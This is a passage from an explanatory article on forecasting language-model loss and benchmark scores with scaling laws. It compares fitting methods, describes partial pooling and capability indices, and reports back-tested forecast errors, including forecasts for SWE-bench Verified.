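Mlodozeniec and Frei generated ten synthetic losses between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOP, with 2% random noise, and fitted a simpler law with three parameters, L = E + A × C^(−α). They found two fits whose errors differ by less than 0.12%. They could prove that the better one is within 0.02% of the minimum error, so the disagreement between the fits is not due to poor optimisation. The loss that one fit predicts at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, 300 times the largest run, is reached by the other at about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, a 74.6-fold difference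 in compute.

The data points in this example come from a formula that the researchers designed to allow several near-best fits. The example proves that such ambiguity can remain even with perfect optimisation, but it doesn't show how common this is.

### Finding every near-best fit

To prove how good a fit is, Mlodozeniec and Frei use branch and bound, a general method that rules out whole regions of parameter values at once. They first rewrite each power-law term. A × N^(−α) becomes K × r^s, where K is the size of the term for the smallest model in the data, r is e^(−α), and s is the natural logarithm of N divided by the smallest N. Since s is never negative for models in the data, raising E, K or r can only raise the predicted losses. The search then proceeds as follows:

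1. Start with a box, meaning a range of allowed values for each parameter.
2. Calculate each run's predicted loss with all parameters at their lowest values in the box, then with all at their highest. Every other fit in the box gives a prediction between these two.
3. Compare that range with the run's actual loss. If the box allows predictions from 2.90 to 3.40 and the actual loss was 2.80, every fit in the box misses by at least 3.5%. If the actual loss is inside the range, count the smallest possible miss as zero.
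4. Combine these smallest misses into a lower bound on the fitting error anywhere in the box.
5. Try one or two actual fits from the box and remember the best fit found so far. Discard any box whose lower bound is worse than the best fit's error.
6. Split the remaining box with the lowest bound in half along its widest side, and repeat from step 2 for both halves.
7. Stop when the best fit's error is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest remaining bound. No fit in the original box can then be better by more than the tolerance.

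A second search finds the highest loss that any near-best fit predicts at a chosen compute. It examines the boxes in order of their highest possible prediction, highest first, discarding those that contain no near-best fit and splitting those it can't yet classify. It stops when the next box contains only fits within a slightly wider tolerance, and uses that box's highest possible prediction as the upper limit. A similar search for the lowest loss gives the lower limit. Repeating both searches at many compute values produces a band, or envelope, around the curve.

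The computation required can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. Calculating each limit took under a minute for the three-parameter example. For the five-parameter laws, which needed very small tolerances, the calculation exceeded the researchers' computing budget, so they used a local search for the four real series.

The guarantee covers every near-best fit, but it doesn't give the probability that the true loss lies within the band. The researchers chose the 1% tolerance in the synthetic example, and its statistical meaning depends on the amount of data. With squared errors and normally distributed scatter, a band containing all fits within 1% of the minimum corresponds to roughly a 25% confidence interval for ten runs and an 88% interval for 240. The method also treats the observed losses as fixed, although repeating the training runs with different random seeds would slightly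 change the losses and therefore change the band.

The band also depends on the formula being right, even when the search works as intended. At 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the band in the synthetic example runs from 0.120 to 0.239, but the true loss is about 0.045. The formula that generated the data has no floor, but its exponent drops from 0.47 to 0.33 partway through the data. A law with a single exponent can only match this flattening with a floor, so all the near-best fits level off too early and overestimate the loss.

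### Why the loss floor is so uncertain

Fits that match the data almost equally well disagree at large scales mostly because their floors differ. The floor usually lies well below any loss in the data. Even the largest Chinchilla runs have losses about 0.40 above the floor estimated in the refit.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models of 4 to 268 million parameters with many randomly chosen hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate). They then fitted the loss law to several independent samples, each based on 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agree well near the data but diverge further out because the estimated floors vary widely between samples. All the samples come from one laboratory using one architecture and one dataset, so sampling error alone is enough to produce the disagreement.

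The same paper reports successful forecasts over shorter distances. Laws fitted to models of up to 34 million parameters predicted the loss well at 268 million parameters, where training took more than 60 times the compute. The researchers had to try 256 hyperparameter settings per model size to get an accurate scaling law, and with only 4 they could see no law at all.

Small models are the most sensitive to these settings, so poor tuning raises their losses more than those of large models. The fitted curve is then too steep, so its forecasts for larger models are too optimistic. More runs with the same poor tuning would narrow the confidence interval without removing this error.

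An uncertain floor can change which of two designs looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared two positions for a network's normalization layers, which keep the numbers passing through it in a stable range. "Pre-norm" places them before each processing step and "post-norm" places them after it. Curves fitted with a separate floor for each design implied that post-norm would eventually perform better, at scales beyond any the researchers had tested, but pre-norm stayed ahead when both designs shared one floor. The two fits predicted the withheld models, at 134 million parameters, about equally well, so that test could not settle the question. The researchers favour pre-norm because it was easier to tune and did better at scales near the data, where the curves are most reliable.

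### From loss to benchmark scores

Benchmark curves can have the same weaknesses. A sigmoid with a free ceiling must also be fitted with an optimiser, which can stop too early, and low scores do not determine its ceiling, much as high losses do not determine the floor. A straight line through logit scores avoids early stopping because least squares gives the best fit by formula. Other lines may fit almost as well, but the ordinary confidence interval accounts for them.

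Uncertainty about loss carries over to scores most directly when a model's score depends only on its loss. According to Lourie and colleagues, this is approximately true as long as the mix of training data stays the same, even if the architecture changes. In that case, two forecasts that differ 14-fold in the compute needed to reach a certain loss also differ 14-fold in the compute needed to reach the corresponding score. Mertens and colleagues estimated that scores rise by 0.79 logits per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a 14-fold difference in compute would raise a score from 50% to 71%, and a 146-fold difference would raise it from 50% to 85%.

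The conversion is rough because that slope comes from models trained on many different datasets. Two frontier models from different developers can have the same loss on a text and still score differently on a benchmark. For tasks with the irregular trends described earlier, the conversion can fail altogether, even among models trained on the same data.

The 14-fold and 146-fold ranges are also for extrapolation 300 times beyond the data, much further than most forecasts of the next larger model. At ten times the largest Chinchilla run, the two sets of parameters in the earlier table differ only 1.7-fold in compute, or about 0.2 logits at the same slope. Single models can scatter around a curve by more than that, about half a logit. But those parameters come from hundreds of runs with a single training recipe. A benchmark curve that depends on a handful of large models from different developers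 allows a much wider range of near-equal fits, even one order of magnitude beyond the data.

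## Adding information from smaller models, model families and other benchmarks

Few large models have known training compute, but there are thousands of scores from smaller models, related models and other tests. Analysts can use these scores to make an estimate more precise, which statisticians call "borrowing strength." This only works if the borrowed data share something with the model being forecast, such as the slope of the curve or an underlying ability.

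### Family effects and partial pooling

An analyst with data from several model families could fit one curve to all of them, but this ignores lasting differences between families. Fitting a separate curve to each family leaves very few points per curve. Partial pooling is a compromise in which all families share a slope but each has its own height:

logit(score) = a + b × x + family effect + residual

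Here x is again the logarithm of compute. The analyst assumes that family effects are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation τ, and that single models scatter around their own family's curve with standard deviation σ. If a family has n known models that lie r above the common curve on average, the estimate of its effect is

r × nτ² / (nτ² + σ²)

The fraction is the weight given to the family's own data. With few models or a large σ, the estimate stays close to zero, the average of all families.

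Suppose τ is 0.5 logits, σ is 0.3, the common curve is known exactly, and the central forecast for the next model is 70%:

| Known models in the family | Weight on the family's own data | Standard deviation of the forecast error | 90% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.58 logits | 47–86% |
| 1 | 74% | 0.40 logits | 55–82% |
| 3 | 89% | 0.34 logits | 57–80% |
| 10 | 97% | 0.31 logits | 58–80% |

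The first known model narrows the interval by 12 points, and the next nine together narrow it by only another 5. Nearly all the remaining width comes from scatter within the family.

### Predicting one benchmark from others

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto describe a way to use data from other benchmarks as well as other model families. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first combination, which roughly measures general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97%.

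The method assumes two relationships. Within a family f, each ability S rises linearly with the logarithm of compute:

S = θ_f × log C + ν_f

The score on a new test then depends on the abilities in the same way for every family:

logit(score) = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + constant

Families differ only in θ and ν, which describe how efficiently they turn compute into ability. These differences can be large. In the paper's data, BLOOM used 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP and scored 31% on MMLU, while Qwen1.5-14B scored 69% with slightly less compute. Within families, however, general ability followed log compute closely, with an R² above 0.9.

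For most of their tests, the researchers fitted the second relationship to the 47 models with up to 8.4 × 10²² FLOP and predicted the scores of the other 30. The tests included four tasks on which earlier work had reported sudden jumps in performance, among them unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The abilities predicted these scores much better than training compute did. The researchers also used the results of weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would do on two collections of agent tasks, but they held out only two models for one collection and one for the other.

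"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" published its fitted formulas in May 2024. A check that September against 20 newer models found that the predictions remained accurate, even for Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with roughly 400 times as much compute as the largest model in the fit. Because the formulas were fixed in advance, the researchers could not have adjusted them to the new results.

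But the formulas use a model's scores on the standard tests, not its training compute, so someone must already have trained and tested the model. The researchers clarified this in July 2024. The method is useful for predicting the result of an expensive test from cheap ones. Forecasting the score of a model that does not exist yet also requires predicting its abilities from compute, using the θ and ν of its family, and errors in that step carry over into the predicted score.

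The standard tests also become less informative for the strongest models. GPT-4 already scored over 95% on HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, so these tests can hardly distinguish it from stronger models.

### Prediction intervals for held-out models

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, start from size and training data instead, and their method produces prediction intervals. They give each model four skills: mathematics, instruction following, common sense and logical reasoning. Each skill is

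θ = family effect + β₁ ln N + β₂ ln D + β₃ ln N × ln D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The family effects come from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1, which sets the unit in which the model measures skill. The expected score on a benchmark is

μ = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−(λ·θ + b)))

Here λ·θ is a weighted sum of the four skills, with weights λ that depend on the benchmark, and b reflects how easy the benchmark is. Cai and colleagues set the guessing parameter g, the floor of the curve, in advance for each benchmark.

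Actual scores scatter around the expected score μ in a beta distribution, which is limited to values between 0 and 1, so intervals can't go past 100%. The variance is μ(1 − μ)/(1 + φ), where φ is larger for benchmarks with less scatter. With a φ of 30, the standard deviation is 8.8 points at an expected score of 60% and 3.9 points at 95%, so intervals narrow near the top of the scale.

Cai and colleagues fitted this model to 12 benchmarks from two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. They counted each fine-tuned version as a separate family from its base model, which gave 170 families for 285 models. With fewer than two models per family on average, the data contain little information about each family's slope, so all families share the same β values. They list separate slopes as future work.

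To calculate an interval, they repeatedly draw plausible parameter values, then a family effect consistent with the scores of the other models in the family, and finally a score from the beta distribution. The middle 95% of these scores form the interval.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on ten held-out models, including Llama 3 70B, Qwen2-72B, Yi-1.5-34B and Gemma 2 9B. Smaller models of the same families stayed in the data, but related models of the same size did not. Nearly all the 95% intervals contained the actual score, though the paper gives no exact coverage figure and shows the interval widths only in charts. Most intervals were narrow, but those for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories, were much wider. Scores on these two benchmarks do not rise consistently with model size.

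This evidence about coverage is encouraging but limited. Four of the ten models are instruction-tuned versions of others on the list, so the ten represent only six lines of development. Errors on different benchmarks are probably related too.

The test also provides little evidence about extrapolation, because only Llama 3 70B and its instruction-tuned version clearly lay beyond the compute range of the fitting data. Llama 3 70B used 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only about 1.7 times as much as Falcon 180B, apparently the largest model left in the fit.

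Cai and colleagues also examined why the intervals were so wide. When they fixed all parameters and family effects at their average estimates, leaving only the scatter in the beta distribution, the intervals kept most of their width. Adding more models of the same sort would therefore narrow them very little. Letting φ vary with model size and training data narrowed some intervals but widened others.

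The estimation error was small partly because other models in the same families had already largely determined the family effects. The error estimate is also valid only if the formula and the shared slopes are right, and the standard errors may be too small. In simulations with ten benchmarks, the 95% confidence intervals for one benchmark's b contained the true value 90% of the time with 100 families but only 53% of the time with 200. Adding data should shrink random error without reducing coverage, so the fitting procedure probably has a bias that remains as data are added.

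In a separate comparison, a curve based on compute alone missed the held-out scores by 14.2 points on average. Adding a family effect reduced the error to 4.8 points, compared with 7.1 for the four-skill model. Cai and colleagues write that they excluded the test models' families from this comparison, but nobody can estimate a family's effect without data from any of its members. The 4.8-point error therefore probably reflects data from other models in the same families, which would make it a poor guide to the error for a new family.

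### Joining benchmarks into one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses other benchmarks to deal with saturation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which places models and tests on a single scale:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

In this formula, C is the model's capability (not compute), D is the test's difficulty and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when C equals D. The method estimates these values together from the available scores, without using compute or release dates.

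Models with scores on more than one test let us put those tests on a common scale. Suppose model P scores 50% on an easy test, model Q scores 88% on that test and 27% on a hard one, and model R scores 50% on the hard one. If we set the easy test's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, P has a capability of 0 and Q has a capability of 2. If the hard test also has a slope of 1, Q's score of 27% implies a difficulty of 3, so R has a capability of 3. P and R are then on the same scale, although they have no test in common.

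An error in the join between the two tests shifts the capability estimates of all models above it. If 5% of the easy test's questions are flawed and its real ceiling is 95%, Q's capability is 2.5 and R's rises to 3.5. If the hard test's slope is really 0.5, its difficulty and R's capability are both 4. Correcting the ceiling raises P's capability by only 0.1, and correcting the slope does not change it. A second model that took both tests would help determine the slope, which is why the method needs many models that have taken more than one test.

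Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and excluded models with results on fewer than four benchmarks. Shifting or scaling all capabilities and difficulties by a constant can leave the predicted scores unchanged, so they fixed the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1. Epoch AI rescales the values for its public index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

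The combined scale has no maximum. When models approach 100% on one test, harder tests can still distinguish them, so the scale stays useful much longer than any single benchmark. But it also saturates if the best models reach the top of every test, so developers have to keep adding harder ones.

The links between benchmarks are weakest for new, hard tests. If the best model scores 3%, the test's difficulty is 3.5 units above that model's capability with a slope of 1, but only 1.7 units above it with a slope of 2. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improve by 0.55 units a year, so the two estimates differ by about three years of progress. They think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, so a new model that does well on them could at first receive too high a capability estimate. The paper's error bars show how far a value can move before the fitting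 error rises by 5%, so they are not probability intervals.

Epoch refits the whole index when new results arrive, which can slightly shift values even for models without new scores. An analyst plotting the index against compute should therefore take all values from the same version.

Turning an index value back into a benchmark score adds error, because a single number can't show which tasks a model is better or worse at. In the paper's data, Claude models did better than their index values predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can recognize places in images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A forecast of the index can be accurate even if the forecast for a particular benchmark has a large error.

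### Capability against training compute

To relate the scale to compute, Ho and colleagues fitted

C = k × ln(training compute) + b

separately to three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The slope k describes the benefit of more compute with the same methods, while an increase in b represents better methods. For each k, they calculated how fast b had risen among the best models. The last two columns of the table follow from their estimates, and the last assumes that compute grows fivefold over the year, as Epoch estimates for frontier models.

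| Source of the slope | k | Yearly gain from better methods | Gain from ten times the compute | Total gain in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.59 |

The yearly totals agree because any progress that compute does not explain counts as better methods. An error in k has little effect on the forecast if compute and methods both keep advancing at their past pace. The effect is large for a planned run with the same methods and ten times the compute, where the forecast gains range from 0.28 to 0.46 units. Including statistical error, the paper's estimates of the yearly reduction in compute needed for the same capability range from none to fiftyfold.

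Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the low slope from Llama 3.1, but they found no strong reason to exclude it. They also assume that k is the same at every scale, because they had too little data to test whether it varies.

A shortage of compute figures limits such comparisons. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) leaves out many of the top performers, including OpenAI's o1, for this reason. Coverage of smaller models is also incomplete because Epoch AI prioritizes testing frontier models, according to its reply in the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

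The missing compute figures may also bias the curve. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose compute is easiest to calculate, optimize more aggressively for benchmarks. If so, a curve fitted to these models is too high for closed models with the same general ability. Its slope may also be wrong if this optimization varies with model size.

### Forecasting a family with no history

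A new frontier family has no earlier members, so forecasters have to guess its effect from the spread among existing families. The estimates by Cai and colleagues show roughly how much uncertainty this adds. For a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, ten times the compute, split evenly between size and data, raises each of the four skills by 1.2 to 1.5 units. One unit is one standard deviation of the family effect, so a family one standard deviation better than average performs as if it had about five or six times the compute. A 90% interval for an unknown family therefore spans a factor of 12 to 21 in compute in either direction, depending on the skill, before adding the scatter of single models.

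That range may be too wide for frontier developers, because the 170 families include many small fine-tuning projects. But the average family effect is a poor central guess for a company with more experience and better data than most. Cai and colleagues describe their families as a working grouping, not a random sample of all possible families.

New methods can also shift the average for the whole frontier. Ho and colleagues extrapolated the capability trend from September 2024 and slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year. They deliberately chose that date as the worst case, just before reasoning models appeared, and every model that advanced the frontier afterwards was a reasoning model. Data from older model families could not have revealed this change in advance.

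According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, distillation, synthetic data and reasoning training have made pre-training compute a less reliable guide to capability. Small models trained in the older way can give a very precise estimate of how scores rose with compute under that training, but the next large model may follow a different slope.

MMLU scores for Meta's Llama models, taken from the data of Ruan and colleagues, provide a simple example. One Llama 2 model scored 44% with 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, and the largest scored 70% with ten times as much. A logit line through these two results, corrected for guessing, predicts 68% for Llama 3 8B, close to its actual 66%. An analyst would conclude from this that the new generation has almost no family effect. But the same line predicts 88% for Llama 3 70B, which used 7.5 times the compute of the largest Llama 2 model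 and scored 79%.

Assuming a practical ceiling of 93% on MMLU would lower the forecast only to 85%. Most of the remaining error comes from the slope, which is much lower between the two Llama 3 models than between the two Llama 2 models. Adding more small models that followed the Llama 2 slope would have narrowed the interval around a forecast that was still too high.

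## Forecast errors when the largest models are held out

The forecast for Llama 3 70B was a back-test with one withheld model, and it missed by 9 points. Researchers have run larger back-tests, with typical errors from less than 1 point to almost 20. The errors depend partly on the forecasting method, but also on which models the researchers withheld, how much larger those models were than the rest, and what the researchers were trying to predict.

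### Which models to withhold

Withholding a random sample of the models, like the cross-validation described earlier, mostly tests interpolation.

In the ten-model example, suppose single models scatter around a correct straight line by half a logit. If an analyst leaves out one model and refits the line, the typical error in predicting that model is

s / √(1 − h)

where s is the scatter and h is the model's leverage in the full fit. This gives 0.53 logits for a model at 10²³ FLOP and 0.95 for the one at 10²⁶. The root-mean-square error over all ten models is 0.59 logits, more than a third below the error for the largest. The calculation also assumes that the line has the right shape. If the true curve bends above 10²⁴ FLOP, only the test on the largest model can reveal it.

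Holding out models by size tests whether the fitted curve still predicts scores at higher compute, and holding them out by release date tests whether it still does after training methods change. The next frontier model will usually be both larger and newer, so a realistic test excludes every model above a compute threshold and every model released after a cutoff date. Otherwise, a small model from the new generation can stay in the fit and leak information about the held-out scores.

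An analyst who already knows the withheld scores may choose a curve, benchmark or cut-off that makes the forecast look more accurate, even without meaning to. A forecast made before the model exists avoids this problem, but in most back-tests the scores are already known.

### Error at different distances

A single average error can hide how quickly forecasts get worse. *Meta Models* (2026) gives an example from Delphi, the open series of training runs mentioned earlier. Its method starts with a Chinchilla-type law for loss and corrects it with TabPFN, a model pretrained to make predictions from small tables of data. The paper uses 81 runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to predict the loss of seven larger ones. Errors are in nats, the unit of loss calculated with natural logarithms.

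| Compute of the withheld runs (FLOP) | Multiple of the largest fitted run | Runs | Average error (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 3.3 | 3 | 0.005 |
| 10²² | 33 | 3 | 0.006 |
| 10²³ | 333 | 1 | 0.032 |

The average error over all seven runs is 0.009, less than a third of the 0.032 error on the most distant run, because the other six are much closer to the data. When the researchers withheld one compute budget at a time within the 81 runs, the average error was 0.004. Neither average is a good guide to the error of a forecast 333 times beyond the data, and even 0.032 is a rough estimate because it comes from a single run.

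The analyst can vary the distance by keeping the fitted models fixed and predicting larger and larger targets, as in the Delphi test, or by keeping the target fixed and removing more and more of the models below it. The second way needs only one expensive model, but each removal leaves fewer points in the fit, so the error grows partly because there is less data.

*ScAn-Bench* (2026), a test suite for scaling methods, sets the target at 20 times the largest compute available to the forecaster and repeats each test with ten random seeds. Using one distance makes methods easy to compare but doesn't show how their errors grow as the distance increases. The suite tests forecasts of loss instead of benchmark scores because benchmark scores are unpredictable.

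Studies also define extrapolation distance differently. Some compare the target model's compute with the total compute of all the fitted models, while others compare it with the compute of the largest fitted model. The distances below use the largest fitted model, so some are longer than those in the papers' own summaries.

### Published models from many developers

Epoch AI's 2023 study, by David Owen, used the 36 model sizes from 11 architectures described earlier. Owen fitted sigmoids to the models at the lower end of the compute range and predicted the scores of the withheld models above them. For aggregate scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult subset of BIG-Bench, the mean absolute error was 6 percentage points when extrapolating across one order of magnitude of compute.

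The error grew gradually with distance. Epoch calculated it over all the withheld models, so the 6-point error apparently includes models less than an order of magnitude away. The error may be somewhat larger for a model a full order of magnitude away.

The method also needs a benchmark on which models have already made some progress, since a sigmoid is hard to extrapolate from its flat early part.

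Single tasks were harder to predict than aggregates. More than half had errors below 10%, but a few had much larger errors than expected under a normal distribution. Many of the tasks with the largest errors used multiple choice as their main measure. Forecasts for single tasks were still clearly better than chance and than a baseline that used each task's average score.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues tested newer models and withheld them by release date. They divided their 38 models into four groups of about equal size and used an expanding window: they fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two groups and predicted the third, and so on. They measured the error only on frontier models, meaning those that no model with less compute, or no earlier model, had outscored.

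They compared six ways of predicting a benchmark score. Two predict the score directly from compute or release date. The other four first predict a general measure of ability and then convert it to a score. That measure is either the first principal component of several benchmarks, which Ruan and colleagues also used, or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The table gives each method's root-mean-square error (RMSE) in percentage points, averaged over six benchmarks.

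| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date gave better forecasts than compute in both two-step comparisons, but slightly worse ones when used directly. It may have done better in the two-step comparisons because a frontier model's release date reflects better methods as well as more compute. In a separate test on all models, not just those at the frontier, release date did worse, with an RMSE of 14.6 points compared with 10.2 for compute.

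RMSE gives large misses extra weight, so it is not directly comparable with Epoch's mean absolute error. If the errors are normally distributed, RMSE is about 1.25 times the mean absolute error, so an RMSE of 11.9 points corresponds to a mean absolute error of about 9.5. That is still larger than Epoch's 6 points, but it comes from separate benchmarks, where errors can't cancel out as they do in an aggregate.

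The ranking of the six routes is uncertain. Each test group has only nine or ten models, few of which are at the frontier, and Pimpale and colleagues warn that this probably makes the errors noisier. If an RMSE of 11.9 came from ten independent errors, its standard error would be about 2.7 points, which is more than the gap between the direct compute route and the route from release date through Elo. Some test periods lasted only two months, and the researchers say they have little evidence of how well the methods work over longer periods.

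### A forecast for SWE-bench Verified in January 2026

In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues also forecast the best models' January 2026 scores on SWE-bench Verified, the programming test discussed earlier. They predicted Elo from release date and then the benchmark score from Elo, because developers no longer published training compute for most frontier models. The outcome therefore tests extrapolation over time and provides little evidence about curves of score against compute.

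The paper gives two forecasts that assume different levels of elicitation, which is the effort put into getting the best performance from a model through prompts, tools and the surrounding software, or scaffold. The low-elicitation forecast was 54% and assumed one simple scaffold for all models. The high-elicitation forecast was 87% and also drew on the best results from public leaderboards. The paper's list of contributions gives slightly different figures, 55% and 85%, for early 2026.

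The closest match to the low-elicitation forecast is a set of runs in which the SWE-bench team tested all models with the same minimal agent. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) gives the top score as 76.8%, by Claude Opus 4.5, which was already available in January. The forecast was therefore about 23 points too low. The top ten models all scored at least 70%.

OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* put the best published score at 80.9% in February, so the high-elicitation forecast was about 6 points too high.

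| | Forecast for January 2026 | Score published by February | Forecast minus score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low elicitation | 54% | 76.8% | −23 points |
| High elicitation | 87% | 80.9% | +6 points |

The largest error was in the predicted gap between the two levels of elicitation. When Pimpale and colleagues made their forecasts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with their simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. They predicted a gap of 33 points for January 2026, but the actual gap was 4. Newer models did almost as well with a minimal agent as with elaborate software. Most of the top ten ran in a high-reasoning mode. The researchers had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they did not account for such methods.

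The comparison is approximate because the two simple scaffolds differed. Pimpale and colleagues gave models three tools and stopped each run after 50 messages or 2 million tokens, whereas SWE-bench provides only a command line. SWE-bench also cautions that results from versions 1 and 2 of its agent may not be comparable. Such details can change scores considerably. Epoch AI reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that scores improved significantly after it upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026.

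Pimpale and colleagues also predicted when scores would reach 90%. With low elicitation, they predicted January 2028, but Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists a score of 97.0% with a minimal agent on 1 September 2026, at least 16 months earlier than predicted. With high elicitation, they predicted March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The best published score was 80.9% in February 2026, so models crossed 90% between then and September, which is within the interval.

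Part of the rise to 97% may not reflect better programming. That score exceeds both ceilings calculated earlier from OpenAI's audit, 83.6% and 89.8%. If Vals AI used the original tests, the top model must have passed at least 67 of the roughly 82 flawed tasks, perhaps because its training data included some of the solutions.

### Controlled series

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* uses Pythia, a family of eight open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model many attempts at 128 GSM8K maths problems and counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts was correct. They fitted the share of solved problems, S, with

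−ln S = E₀ + C₀ / C^α

which is the power law of Krajewski and colleagues with an added floor, E₀.

The target was always the largest Pythia model at the end of its training, at 2.2 × 10²² FLOP. The researchers repeatedly lowered the maximum compute of the models in the fit and measured the error in predicting the target's −ln S. Forecasts were reliable when the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute for 1 or 100 attempts per problem, and within about one and a half for 10,000 attempts. When the fit included only models further below the target, the errors grew and the fitted parameters became unstable.

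At best, the error for 1 or 100 attempts was about 10% of −ln S. A forecast with that error would fall between 47% and 54% for a true score of 50%, and between 3.7% and 6.7% for a true score of 5%. The relative error was larger for 10,000 attempts, but −ln S is close to zero when a model solves nearly all problems, so even an error of a few percentage points is large in relative terms.

The researchers also tried replacing compute with model size and training data as separate inputs. This fitted the existing models better but didn't predict the target much better. A third version used the probability that each model gave to correct reference solutions. Its parameters were stable even when the researchers fitted it only to models with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute, but its forecasts were about as accurate overall as those of the other two.

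Two orders of magnitude may be optimistic for separately trained models. The data include partly trained versions of each model, so when the compute limit is high, the fit can include earlier versions of the target itself. The test also has only one target, so it doesn't show how much the error would vary between models.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI predicted scores over a similar distance in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024). They separately trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and used it to predict the scores of two larger models of the same design, which had about 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest ladder model. They first predicted each larger model's loss on the correct answers from its size and training data, then used a sigmoid to convert this loss to a score.

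| Benchmark | Error for the 7-billion-parameter target (points) | Error for the 13-billion-parameter target (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| HellaSwag | +1.2 | +2.1 |
| PIQA | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| Social IQa | −1.2 | −1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | +3.1 | +3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | −5.2 | −3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | −8.0 | −10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | −10.4 | −11.1 |
| Average size of the error | 3.8 | 4.2 |

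A minus sign means the forecast was too low. The errors are similar for both targets, so they don't look like random noise. The same fitted curves produced both forecasts, and a curve that is too low on ARC-Challenge at 80 times the compute will probably still be too low at 200 times. The two targets therefore provide much less evidence than two independent tests would.

The small errors also depend on how the researchers chose and scored the benchmarks. They scored MMLU by which answer the model gave the highest probability, because small models visibly improve on that version. On the more common version, in which a model reads the options and picks a letter, scores improve little until models have several billion parameters. They also left out BoolQ and WinoGrande because the ladder models' scores on them did not rise steadily with scale.

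Averaging over tasks makes forecasts more accurate. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) predicted the average error rate on 17 tasks to within 1 percentage point for a model with about 24 times the compute of the largest one in the fit. They found single tasks harder to predict. In the ladder results, the forecast of the average score across the eight tasks is off by only 2.7 to 2.8 points, because forecasts that are too high partly offset those that are too low.

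The fit behind that forecast used only six models, but these were unusually well tuned because Gadre and colleagues had chosen the basic designs after training 435 small models. The team also kept only the 17 of 46 tasks on which at least one small model scored 10 points above chance.

Other tests that extrapolated less far also went well. Krajewski and colleagues had average errors below 3 points when forecasting up to 6.7 times the compute. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fitted curves to runs of up to 10²⁰ FLOP and used them to set the training budget for a run about 12 times larger. The goal was to match GPT-3 13B's estimated 0.3852 on CORE, a combined benchmark score, and the model scored 0.3865. This is a good result, but it is only one run.

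Developers have made forecasts across much larger gaps in compute. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes an accurate forecast of the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's pass rate on part of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It recorded that forecast before training ended but left out the 15 hardest problems.

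Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes a forecast of the 405-billion-parameter model's score on ARC-Challenge. Meta predicted the model's loss on the test from runs of up to 10²² FLOP, about 1/3,800 of the model's own training compute, and used older, larger models to help convert the loss to a score. The forecast was slightly too low. But as Bhagia and colleagues point out, it covers a single selected task. Companies also have little reason to publish failed forecasts, so published successes don't show how often such forecasts work.

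### Loss within one percent in particle physics

The most accurate recent forecasts are of loss rather than test scores. In *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) studied models that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. They fitted a Chinchilla-type law to 136 training runs of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP before training five larger models, the largest with 113 times as much compute. The forecast loss was off by 0.26% on average and by 0.66% at most.

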